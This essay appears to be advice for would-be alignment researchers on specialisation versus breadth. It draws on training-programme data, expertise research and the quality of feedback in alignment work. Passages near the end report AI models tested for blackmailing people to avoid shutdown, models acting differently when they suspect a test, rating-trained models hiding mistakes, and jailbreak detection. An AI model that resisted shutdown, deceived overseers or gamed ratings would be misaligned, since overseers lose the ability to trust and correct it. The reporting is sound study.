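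MATS replied that by "talent needs" it meant the jobs and grants that existed, not those that ought to exist. It mostly disagreed with the critics about which research would help, and pointed out that newcomers to unconventional theory would find few mentors, jobs or grants. Even with plenty of money, it was not clear that funding talented young researchers for one to three years would work if they lacked mentors and useful feedback. The critics wanted MATS to press funders to change this, and not only serve the existing market.

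Both sides agree that there are few jobs in unconventional theory. Someone who needs a salary next year has much more reason to pay attention to vacancies than someone planning five years of training, since employers' expectations changed noticeably in about 18 months.

### Do good coders make good research fellows?

The way training programmes select applicants also shows how much engineering skill matters to them. For the summer of 2026, MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers. It scored applicants for experimental research 50% on research skill, 35% on technical skill and 15% on soft skills. The technical score was 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so engineering made up 28% of the total score and mathematics 7%.

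These weights are averages across different kinds of research. MATS (2026) analysed its own selection data and found that interpretability mentors weighted mathematics and research skill heavily. Mentors in scalable oversight and AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned) cared more about software engineering and soft skills. The best preparation therefore depends on the area someone wants to enter, even within experimental alignment research.

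Until 2025, applicants also took a standard timed programming test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared the scores with admissions and with mentors' later ratings in three successive groups of fellows. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one between 70% and 78% of the time. Among fellows, however, higher scores did not go with better ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

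In 2024 MATS suggested that, between two people with the same score on this kind of test, the faster one was the stronger Iterator. The later data cast doubt on the test itself, and the 2026 analysis recommends dropping it or giving it less weight.

Coding may still matter. Each group had only 57 to 71 fellows with both a test score and a rating, and mentors rated only the people who got in, which can hide a real effect. Suppose a programme marks coding and research out of ten and admits everyone with a total of at least 14. Someone with 5 for coding needs at least 9 for research, while someone with 9 for coding needs only 5. Among those admitted, the better coders will tend to be weaker researchers, so mentors might rate stronger and weaker coders equally even though both skills help.

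The data suggest that above MATS's admission standard, being even better at timed programming puzzles makes little difference. They are much weaker evidence about beginners, or about skill with large codebases, which short tests barely measure. Anthropic and OpenAI, which jointly run a group within MATS, test its applicants' research engineering with a five-hour exercise, according to MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*. MATS's own scores for those applicants barely correlated with their results on the exercise, though the comparison covered only a narrow range of strong candidates.

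Other information in the applications did not predict mentors' ratings well either. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, education, test scores and reviewers' marks together accounted for 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the group. Much of the remaining variation probably depends on the project and on how well the fellow and mentor work together. A rejection from a programme like this is therefore weak evidence of how well a newcomer would do in the field.

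### Who enters the programmes, and where do they go?

ARENA provides better evidence about engineering than MATS does, because its courses teach engineering. Its January 2026 course had 29 participants, from about 370 applications. The course that began in May received 571 applications, and 26 people finished it. Seven of the January group were software engineers, compared with only one of the May group, in which twelve people held or were working towards a doctorate. Participants could already code when they started, since ARENA screens applicants with a coding test.

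Eight of the 26 people who finished the later course were already doing AI safety work or had come from a fellowship, which at least shows that it is possible to enter the field first and take an engineering course afterwards.

Participants in the May group estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average, compared with five weeks on the course. Their estimates ranged from 1.3 weeks for evaluating language models to 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning, each of which took one week on the course. Participants also rated their own skills much higher by the end, though their skills were not independently tested. One said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

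It is much harder to tell whether the course got anyone a job. When it ended in June, six of the 26 participants had full-time safety jobs lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six had applications in progress, and two of those applications came about because the applicants were at ARENA. Of the January group, four were in hiring processes when their course ended, one as a result of the course, and 24 more were applying or planning to apply. ARENA collected these figures on the last day of each course, so they don't show how many of those applications succeeded.

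MATS has followed its graduates for longer. In a 2024 survey of its first four groups, MATS heard back from 72 people, 46% of those it could have reached. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of them, a master's for 40% and a doctorate for 20%. About half had jobs or internships in alignment or related safety work, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%.

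The response rate implies about 157 graduates, of whom roughly 56 reported doing alignment work. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the graduates who didn't respond did such work, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS reports that 80% of its graduates from before 2025 work on AI safety or security and that 10% co-founded start-ups in the field. The start-up figure gives some support to the view that existing employers' vacancies understate the demand for people with new ideas.

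Graduates credit MATS with more than technical training. In a 2025 MATS survey, 32 respondents said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, more than named any other benefit. But a stronger résumé, professional connections and a mentor's reference were mentioned 75 times in total. MATS warns that successful graduates were more likely to respond. The skills graduates gained were also not necessarily engineering skills. One former machine learning engineer told MATS in the earlier survey that they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job.

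MATS would probably have a high placement rate even if it taught people nothing, because many of the people it picks would have found good jobs anyway. Its co-director, Ryan Kidd, told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that "we are picking the best people", rather than those the programme could improve most. This makes sense if the aim is to produce research leaders and mentors quickly. But comparing the people it picks with typical applicants would mostly measure how well MATS selects.

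A fairer test would compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out. MATS put about 63 applicants on a waiting list in 2026, and researchers could compare their careers over the next few years with those of the lowest-ranked people who received offers. To measure the effect of engineering training in particular, ARENA could fill its last few places by lottery from equally strong applicants, then check a year or two later how many people in each group, those who got a place and those who didn't, were working in alignment.

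## When does early specialization pay off in other fields?

Until someone runs such a comparison in alignment, the best evidence on early specialization comes from other fields, such as chess, music, firefighting and pure mathematics. Long practice at one thing helps much more in some of these fields than in others. Both the quality of feedback and how quickly the field's knowledge changes seem to matter. These two factors are easy to confuse, but they can lead to opposite advice.

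### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth wrote about wicked environments in 2001 and later defined them more precisely. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, compare the information in the setting where a person learns something (L, for learning) with the information in the setting where the person uses it (T, for target). In a kind environment L and T match closely, whereas in a wicked one L may cover only part of T, include things that have nothing to do with T, or be unrelated to T altogether.

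In *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, Didau (2015) quotes one of Hogarth's examples of a kind environment, weather forecasting. Forecasters know a lot about how weather systems develop, have plenty of current data, and soon find out whether the forecast was right. The task also changes little from day to day.

A loan officer may be less lucky. Suppose the officer approves 500 of 1,000 applications, and 475 of those borrowers repay. The officer sees a 95% success rate and concludes that they are good at spotting reliable people, but never learns what the other 500 applicants would have done. If 475 of those would also have repaid, the officer did no better than someone choosing at random. Ten more years of lending would make the officer more confident without improving their judgment, because L contains only the approved applicants, while T contains everyone who applies.

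The officer could fix this by approving a few rejected applicants at random and tracking how many repay. MATS's mentor ratings have the same limitation.

Feedback can also be misleading. Hogarth's best-known case is an early twentieth-century physician who often suspected that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. Many of them did develop typhoid, because he had given it to them, and each new case made him more confident in his judgement.

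According to Hogarth and colleagues, a learner who keeps making mistakes in a kind environment must be handling the information badly, because the information is good enough. In a wicked environment, the task itself can cause the errors, and more of the same practice may not help. Brooker (2019), in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, applies this to the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test that ended in the explosion, later asked how the operators should have compensated for design errors they did not know about. They could not have learned of those errors from their experience, however well they applied it. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, concludes that people who build systems should make them as kind as possible for the people who run them.

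### When experience produces good judgement

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to this subject with opposite experiences of expert judgment. Klein had studied fire commanders, who made good decisions quickly under pressure. Early in his career, Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He still felt certain after he learned this.

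Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about how far to trust experts' intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they found that they mostly agreed. They argue that people develop skilled intuition only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen, and when they get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

These conditions follow from a simple account of what intuition is. An expert notices something in the situation that brings to mind a similar pattern and what to do about it. Researchers have estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. Fire commanders work in a similar way. Klein found that they usually thought of only one plan, though he had expected them to compare two. They imagined how that plan would play out, and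 changed or dropped it if they saw a problem.

Experts may have this skill without being able to explain it. Nurses in one newborn intensive care unit could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and listed the signs they used. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The list became the basis of a training programme for new nurses.

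A regular environment can still involve chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but the better bet wins more often over time, so players can learn to recognize it. In long-range political forecasting, by contrast, Philip Tetlock found after some 15 years of research that highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task, since large historical developments are too complex to predict.

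Sometimes the regularities exist but nobody has had a chance to learn them. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. Firefighters can't learn how long such a building will stand from decades of fighting house fires.

The same person can be an expert at one task and a poor judge of another, even within one job. Auditors may be good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think that most professions are like this and that people have trouble seeing where their own expertise ends. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to skill. For example, an investment analyst who gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgements may become just as confident about long-term ones, where feedback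 is late, sparse and ambiguous.

A simple formula often does better than an expert where cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with predictions from formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in eight, and there was no real difference in the other 65. The formulas were often wrong too, but they applied weak evidence consistently, which people find hard to do.

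### Epstein's argument for breadth

David Epstein's 2019 book *Range: Why Generalists Triumph in a Specialized World* applies Hogarth's distinction to career advice. In a kind environment such as chess, the rules stay the same, patterns repeat and players soon see the results of their moves. Someone who starts early and practises narrowly gains an advantage that latecomers struggle to make up. Epstein argues that most modern work is more wicked, because the rules are unclear, old patterns may not apply and people must often solve problems they haven't practised. He therefore recommends trying several fields and specialising later, so that people can carry ideas from one field into another.

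Epstein claims that narrow practice helps less in wicked environments and that breadth helps more in them. These claims need different evidence. Kahneman and Klein's work supports the first, at least for intuitive judgement, but the second doesn't follow from it. For example, if nobody can predict political events decades ahead, a person who has studied five subjects can't do it either.

Tetlock's research somewhat supports the second claim. Forecasters who drew on many different ideas did somewhat better than those who explained everything with one big theory. But the two groups differed in how they thought, and someone can think flexibly without having trained in several fields.

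Another argument for breadth is that specialists get stuck in habits. In a 1942 experiment, Abraham Luchins gave people a series of water-jug puzzles that they could all solve by the same method, then puzzles that also had a much easier solution. For example, if three jugs hold 23, 49 and 3 units, you can measure out 20 units by filling the 49-unit jug and pouring off 23, then 3, then 3 again, but you can also just fill the 23-unit jug and pour off 3. None of the people who had learned the long method on the full series found the short one.

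Luchins warned a second group to be careful after they had done the same practice puzzles, and more than 60% of them found the easy solution. The experiment shows that practice can keep people from noticing better methods. But the habit formed after only a few puzzles, and a short warning broke it for most people, so the experiment is weak evidence for spending years on other subjects.

Brooker recommends *Range* but warns that, like other popular science books, it often goes further than the research supports. We can check parts of the book's argument against two large studies, one of practice and one of mathematicians.

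### How much does practice explain?

Modern research on practice began in 1993, when the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues asked violinists how much deliberate practice they had done, meaning structured activity designed to improve performance. By age 20, the best violinists had averaged more than 10,000 hours, good violinists about 7,800, and the least accomplished group about 4,600. Ericsson's team concluded that differences in practice largely explain differences in skill.

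Macnamara and colleagues (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 88 studies, with 11,135 participants in total, that had recorded how much people practised and how well they performed. They squared the average correlation between the two, r, to get the share of the variation in performance that goes along with differences in practice. If r is 0.5, for example, that share is 25%. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2018) later published a *Corrigendum*, and *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) gives the corrected figures.

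| Field | Share of variation explained by practice, 2014 | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | Less than 1% | 1% |
| All fields together | 12% | 14% |

Macnamara and colleagues also sorted the activities by how predictable they were. In the 2014 results, practice explained 24% of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency. If practice and performance both follow bell curves, then of two people picked at random, the one who has practised more will perform better about 66% of the time in a highly predictable activity and about 57% of the time in an unpredictable one, compared with 50% if practice and performance were unrelated.

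This fits the first half of Epstein's argument, but "predictable" does not mean "kind" here. Macnamara and colleagues classified activities by how much the situation can change while a person plans and carries out an action, and by how many actions are possible. A pilot who practises engine failures in a simulator faces an unpredictable, rapidly changing situation but gets excellent feedback, finding out within minutes whether the response worked. The analysis therefore doesn't directly test whether practice helps less when feedback is poor.

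The low figure for professions also deserves little weight. It rests on seven results from 321 people in computer programming, flying military aircraft, refereeing football and selling insurance. An average across four such different jobs is almost no use to a would-be programmer. The education figure comes mostly from university students' grades. Students who already know a subject need to study less for the same grade, which would weaken the link between study time and grades even if studying works well.

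Practice can greatly improve everyone's performance and still explain little of the difference between people. If one learner goes from a score of 50 to 70 in 1,000 hours, and another goes from 20 to 70 in 3,000 hours, both have improved a lot, but the one who practised three times as much is no better at the end. Hambrick and colleagues stress this distinction and describe a student who raised the number of random digits he could remember from 7 to 79 with more than 200 hours of training. Someone deciding whether to practise mostly wants to know how much they would improve, which the percentages in the table don't measure.

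The studies may also overstate the importance of practice. Practice explained 20% of the variation in performance when interviewers asked people to remember their hours, but only 5% when people kept a log. People who know they are good may overestimate how much they practised. Practice may also be partly a result of ability, since people tend to give up things they don't do well.

Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies because he thought they hadn't measured deliberate practice as he defined it. Hambrick and colleagues replied that his definition had shifted. He sometimes required a teacher to design the practice and sometimes let learners design it themselves, and he had earlier cited several of the rejected studies as evidence for his own view. Their complaint seems fair, but practice under a good teacher may still help more than these averages suggest. If it does, the averages would be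 a better guide for people who study alone than for people with a mentor.

Early specialization has the clearest support in chess. Two studies found that players who started younger had higher ratings even after the researchers accounted for how much they had practised, so an early start may have some value of its own. But the amount of practice players need varies widely. In a study of 90 members of a Buenos Aires club, those who became masters had needed between about 3,000 and 23,600 hours. In a later analysis of sport, practice explained only 1% of the variation in performance among elite athletes, probably in part because they had all practised a great deal.

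These studies compared people who had practised one activity more with people who had practised it less, not specialists with generalists. So even a perfect result for unpredictable activities would leave the second half of Epstein's argument untested.

### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

*Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) compares specialists and generalists directly. It is usually hard to tell whether a fast-moving field favours specialists or whether good specialists make a field move fast. The collapse of the Soviet Union made it easier to separate the two. Soviet mathematicians were very strong, but the government restricted their travel and stopped them from publishing abroad. When the restrictions ended around 1989, decades of their results reached the rest of the world at once. The Soviets were much further ahead in some subfields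 than in others, so some parts of mathematics suddenly sped up while others changed much less.

Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, for example, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A visiting Soviet mathematician told him that people in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems, which Diaconis described to the *New York Times* in 1990 as "a whole new world".

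The study followed 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union between 1980 and 2000. All of them had published at least four papers before the collapse. To measure how widely each person worked, the researchers used the 33 subfields of pure mathematics and calculated

D = 1 − √(p₁² + p₂² + … + p₃₃²)

where each p is the share of the person's papers in one subfield. Someone who published in only one subfield has D = 1 − √1 = 0, and the study counted these people as specialists. Someone who divided their papers equally between two subfields has D = 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.29. The generalists were the top tenth, and the cut-off was also about 0.29. The broadest person in the sample scored 0.531, which is about what you would get by spreading your papers evenly over four or five subfields.

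The researchers then looked at how each group's output changed after 1989. They counted every paper as one, plus the number of citations it later received, so that influential papers counted for more. If the change for generalists in the less affected subfields is set at 100, the study's estimates work out roughly as follows:

| Subfields | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Less affected by Soviet results | 100 | 78 |
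| Most affected by Soviet results | 63 | 90 |

Specialists' output relative to generalists' fell by about 22% in the slower subfields and rose by about 43% in the subfields that sped up (90 / 63 = 1.43). Teodoridis and colleagues report a figure of 83%, which compares these two changes (1.43 / 0.78 = 1.83). It does not mean that specialists in the fast subfields produced 83% more than the generalists there.

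Most of the shift came from generalists doing worse. Their index was 63 in the fast subfields and 100 elsewhere, while specialists' was 90 and 78. Teodoridis and colleagues suggest this is because new results are easier to use if you already know a subfield well enough to see which gaps they fill, and because generalists have to keep up with several subfields at once. Generalists also lost out in the competition for collaborators. In the fast subfields, they had 31% fewer than generalists elsewhere, after allowing for earlier differences, while specialists had 18% more than specialists elsewhere.

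In slow-moving subfields, specialists may gradually run out of new ways to combine the ideas they know, and someone who can bring in a method from outside has an advantage. The slower pace also gives generalists time to keep up.

The study is strong on cause and effect because the mathematicians did not bring about the change themselves, and the groups had shown no sign of drifting apart this way before 1989. Soviet mathematicians also emigrated and competed for jobs, which might have hurt generalists more. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis for Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, and found the same pattern.

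The study has limits as a guide to other fields, some of which Teodoridis and colleagues point out. The new Soviet results added to what mathematicians already knew rather than overturning it. In a scientific revolution, such as the one Einstein started in physics, specialists may hold on to ideas that no longer work, and their advantage could disappear. The researchers also say it's unclear what their findings mean for people who specialise in a tool with many uses. Machine learning engineering is such a tool, so an engineer who practises nothing else could still work on a wide range of problems.

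### Feedback and pace of change

Epstein's argument and the Soviet study can lead to opposite advice because Epstein is concerned with whether people can learn the right lessons from experience, while Teodoridis and colleagues measured what happened when new knowledge arrived faster. A field can have any combination of good or poor feedback and fast or slow change.

| Feedback | Pace of change | Example | Epstein's argument favours | The Soviet result favours |
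|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and truthful | Slow | Classical piano | Early specialization | Breadth |
| Quick and truthful | Fast | Programming with new tools | Early specialization | Specialization |
| Late or misleading | Slow | Judging in court | Breadth | Breadth |
| Late or misleading | Fast | Investing in new technologies | Breadth | Specialization |

The disagreement about the piano is easier to settle, because a pianist mostly needs to play existing music extremely well, while the mathematicians had to produce something new. Years of narrow practice can be the right preparation for performing even if breadth would help with invention, so a composer might benefit from different advice than a pianist would.

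The last row is harder to judge. An investor in new technologies may wait ten years to learn whether a decision was good, and by then both the technology and the market have changed. The investor needs to specialise to understand what is happening now, yet years of specialised experience may not improve their decisions. Neither Macnamara's analysis nor the Soviet study tested this combination. Mathematicians can usually find out whether a proof is correct, even if they wait much longer to learn whether the result was important. The Soviet study shows what happened when such a field sped up, but not whether specialists would also have gained in a field where nobody could check the work.

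Kahneman and Klein's point about uneven expertise suggests a partial answer. The investor could specialise in tasks with good feedback, such as checking whether a prototype works or whether a company's accounts add up. When deciding whether to invest, they could write down their reasons and predictions in advance, compare notes with people who know other fields, and rely less on how confident they feel. Klein also recommends what he calls a premortem. Before starting, the team imagines that the project has failed badly, and each member spends two minutes writing down why.

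This division of work applies to any field whose tasks differ in their feedback, and alignment is clearly one of them. Asking what a person will do in the field each day is therefore more useful than asking whether the field is kind or wicked.

One person does not have to supply all the breadth a research group needs. Teodoridis and colleagues think that specialists and generalists can complement each other in a group, and that the right mix depends partly on how fast the field is moving. After 1989, specialists in the slower subfields began to work more often with generalists and less often with other specialists. A newcomer may be more useful as whichever type the group has fewer of.

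### From averages to one person's choice

These results are hard to apply to a 22-year-old graduate deciding between a coding course and a philosophy degree. Many of the chess players and musicians in the practice research began as children, and the mathematicians had already published several papers. Research on when students specialise at university examines a more similar decision, although it measures different outcomes.

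In the Soviet study, a "generalist" was someone who worked in two or more subfields of pure mathematics, so a researcher who published equally on interpretability and scalable oversight would count as one. The study isn't evidence about people who divide their time between subjects as far apart as programming and public policy. Combining distant subjects might lead to more original ideas, but it takes longer to learn each one well enough to contribute.

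The researchers measured success by things such as citations, exam grades and chess ratings. Citations show what others in the field found useful, which is a reasonable measure in pure mathematics. But if most of a field is working on the wrong question, a specialist in that question may collect many citations and achieve little. MATS's critics raised much the same worry about hiring.

Finally, people usually have to choose whether to specialize before they know how fast their field will move. For a mathematician in 1980, working across several subfields was a sensible choice by the standards of the time, and it continued to work well in the slower-moving subfields. It turned out badly in integral equations, where Soviet mathematicians had made the greatest advances, for reasons that almost nobody could have foreseen.

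## Does alignment work give fast and truthful feedback?

Alignment researchers learn from the models they have now, but much of their work is for models that nobody has built yet. In Hogarth's terms, the learning setting (L) consists of models whose outputs people can still read and check, while the target setting (T) includes systems that may act in ways people can't follow. L and T are nearly the same for someone trying to stop a current chatbot from flattering its users, but they may be very different for someone who wants to know whether the same fix would work on a far more capable system.

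### Four tasks and their feedback

The tasks below are all common in alignment research. The times are rough and depend on the size of the model.

| Task | Time to a result | What the result is evidence about | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a training bug | Minutes to days | Whether the code does what its author intended | Whether the experiment was worth running |
| Running a small interpretability experiment | Hours to days | What one model's internal numbers carry, on the data tried | Whether other models and other data would give the same result |
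| Training a behaviour into a model and testing it | Days to weeks | How that model behaves in the tests | How it behaves where nobody can check |
| Judging whether a research direction will hold for future systems | Years | The models that developers built in the meantime | Systems more capable than those |

Debugging gives the best feedback. When a model isn't learning, a standard check is to train it repeatedly on the same eight examples. If the code works, the model will memorise them and its training loss will fall almost to zero. If the loss stays high, something is probably broken, and the engineer knows this within minutes. The experience stays useful because next year's training code will break in many of the same ways.

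A small interpretability experiment is almost as quick. A researcher can train and test a linear probe in an afternoon, then make the test harder by using a different kind of statement. The results are reliable, but only for the model tested.

Training a behaviour into a model takes longer, and the result depends on the test. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) describes how Anthropic measures the results. An auditing model receives a scenario, such as one in which the target model faces imminent shutdown unless it harms people, and tries to get the target to misbehave. A third model then judges what happened. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure his team has. To stop models from, for example, blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, the team added some example answers, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. From Claude Sonnet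 4.5 onwards, this kind of misbehaviour fell to almost nothing in the tests. Models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested, but Leike thought this had only a small effect on Anthropic's results at the time.

Feedback on research directions is far slower. In early 2024, one worry was that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, might by itself produce a misaligned agent once scaled up enough. Evan Hubinger put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 5–10%. By November 2025, much larger models still behaved like predictors, and Hubinger lowered the figure to 1–5% in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). An engineer who fixed one bug every working day would have received more than 400 corrections in that time, while Hubinger received one, which could still turn out to be wrong when someone trains a larger model.

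### How sparse autoencoders misled their developers

Feedback can also be fast and misleading, even for careful researchers. From about 2023, many people in interpretability worked on a method called the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Many researchers believed that each number in a model's internal list, h, mixed several concepts together, which would make the list hard to read directly. An SAE is a small network that tries to rebuild h from a few items in a much longer list of directions, in the hope that each direction will stand for one concept:

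ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here each d is a direction that the SAE has learned, b is a constant, and each f shows how active that direction is. No f can be negative, and most should be zero. In the basic version, training adjusts the SAE to make this number small:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part measures how badly ĥ reproduces h. The second part penalizes using many directions at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find. Afterwards, they look at the texts that activate a direction and try to work out what it means.

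Both parts of the loss gave researchers quick scores. A new design was an improvement if it reproduced h more accurately with the same number of active directions. For example, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) presented a design that did better on this trade-off than earlier training methods. But nobody could check whether the directions matched the concepts the model used, because nobody had a list of those concepts.

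An SAE could score well and still lose something important. Suppose it reproduces 95% of the variation in h, and information about whether a user intends harm accounts for only 1% of it. All of that information could be in the 5% that the SAE fails to reproduce.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on the Google DeepMind team that Nanda leads, tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting prompts in which a user asked for something harmful. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already make something useful possible. Some harmful prompts included a "jailbreak", which is text designed to get past a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with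 jailbreaks and disguises that the detectors had not seen.

The team had expected SAEs to have an advantage here because a detector that used only a few meaningful concepts should have been less likely to pick up accidental patterns than a linear probe that used all of h. Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompt. A detector based on one SAE direction couldn't fit the training examples. A detector based on about 20 directions did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones, so it would have looked fine if it had been tested only on familiar kinds.

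The researchers checked whether their comparison was unfair to the SAEs. They trained the SAEs further on conversations, since the originals had been trained mostly on other text, but this closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on ĥ instead of h. That probe did worse on the new prompts too, which suggests that the SAEs were losing relevant information.

SAEs did help the team notice that harmful and harmless prompts in its data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team fixed this before the final comparison, and the fix may have helped the linear probes. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also spot problems like these. In their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they were "initially tricked by promising results" several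 times. Each time, the SAE's advantage disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare it with.

Researchers have no list of the true concepts in a real model, so later work tested SAEs on artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put known features into the data and found that SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Real models may differ from this setup, but the result makes it harder to blame the earlier failures on one badly chosen task.

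Google DeepMind's team made SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues said their experiment alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had also reported failures, and there were few convincing successes. They still thought SAEs could help people explore behaviour they didn't understand. They advised researchers to spend much less effort on improving the quick scores and more on finding out why SAEs failed at practical tasks.

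The experiment that exposed the problem was also fairly quick, so this case isn't an argument against experiments, and making the comparison fair took real engineering skill. But a linear probe is one of the first things a newcomer to interpretability learns to build, and people who could build much more complicated systems had spent a long time improving SAEs without a convincing comparison of this kind. More coding practice probably wouldn't have made them run it sooner, because they needed to ask what a better score would allow anyone to do.

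By December 2025 the team had turned this lesson into a policy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it proposed measuring progress by experiments on "proxy tasks", which stand in for the safety problems researchers want to solve. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the less it may reflect the real aim. Detecting harmful prompts could therefore become a misleading measure of progress, as the reconstruction score did.

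Judging research by its results on current tasks also risks giving up on good ideas too early. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that people can hardly ever say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. This is a fair objection to judging all research that way, but it is less help to someone choosing a project, since most ideas with no visible use don't lead to breakthroughs.

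### Carlsmith's distinction

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, offered a useful way to sort these questions in a 2025 essay. Carlsmith wanted to know which alignment research AI systems could safely take over, and work is easier to automate when people can tell whether it is any good. The essay therefore groups research by how people check it:

- **"Number go up" work** has a clear score to improve, such as how often a model cheats on a set of tasks.
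- **Empirical alignment research** resembles ordinary science. People have to interpret results and decide what to try next, but different interpretations often make different predictions, which they can test.
- **Conceptual alignment research** has neither experiments nor formal proofs to settle it, so people have to think and argue.

SAE research has involved all of these. Improving the reconstruction score is number-go-up work, and testing whether SAEs help detect harmful prompts is empirical research. Whether any such method could reveal the intentions of a system much smarter than people is, for now, a conceptual question.

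Research counts as conceptual here, rather than empirical, only if people have to judge it before they can test it, however abstract its ideas are. Carlsmith points out that Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance in the ordinary sense, but scientists could test its predictions. The category can therefore shrink as more ideas become testable. When researchers first proposed having AI systems debate each other, in 2018, they could do little more than argue about whether it would work on advanced systems. They can now run many more of the relevant experiments.

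Carlsmith thinks people are much worse at judging conceptual research than ordinary science, and cites long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics as evidence. Alignment researchers have similar disagreements. Some think conceptual work is almost the only kind that matters, while others think it is almost irrelevant.

Carlsmith takes a position between these. Carlsmith thinks people will probably need more conceptual work to build superintelligence safely, including threat models and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). But he is cautiously optimistic that, without major conceptual advances, people can reach the more modest goal of building an AI system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. Researchers could then use such systems to run huge numbers of experiments, including some on how to check conceptual work.

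Even if this is right, someone has to decide whether the first such system is safe enough to trust. Carlsmith accepts that this decision is partly conceptual, because people must combine many different results into one judgement about risk. An engineer might produce several of those results without getting any practice at combining them.

### How far will trial and error go?

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. John Wentworth argued in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that alignment researchers should concentrate on the cases where this doesn't work, because if trial and error is enough to align AI, people will probably survive even without extra effort.

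Feedback can fail when people hide problems that they mean to fix. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers remove the messages and let the program fail silently, so the dashboard improves but customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks training a model on human ratings creates a similar problem by rewarding the model for mistakes that the raters overlook.

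People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator and gets a design that works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Some harms also take too long to show up in a test. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory trial would have shown what decades of lead pollution did to people.

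Asking an AI for advice may not help. Wentworth describes a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. If one AI warns that the powder will explode and another says it is for a magic ritual, the lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, even after hearing them debate.

These examples show how trial and error can fail, but Wentworth's conclusion about where to work also depends on whether enough people will do trial and error well and in time. Hubinger expects developers to manage the easily detected problems but says they could still fail. If developers are short of people, another good experimenter might matter a great deal even when every problem is fixable.

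Hubinger and Leike, both at Anthropic, agree on much of the evidence. They think recent models are fairly well aligned, but that this has been the easy version of the problem because people can still read what the models do. Leike writes that once people no longer understand a model's actions, improving the model would be more like raising a score on a test that they can't look at and don't fully trust. In 2025, Leike's team spent much of its oversight research on hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress.

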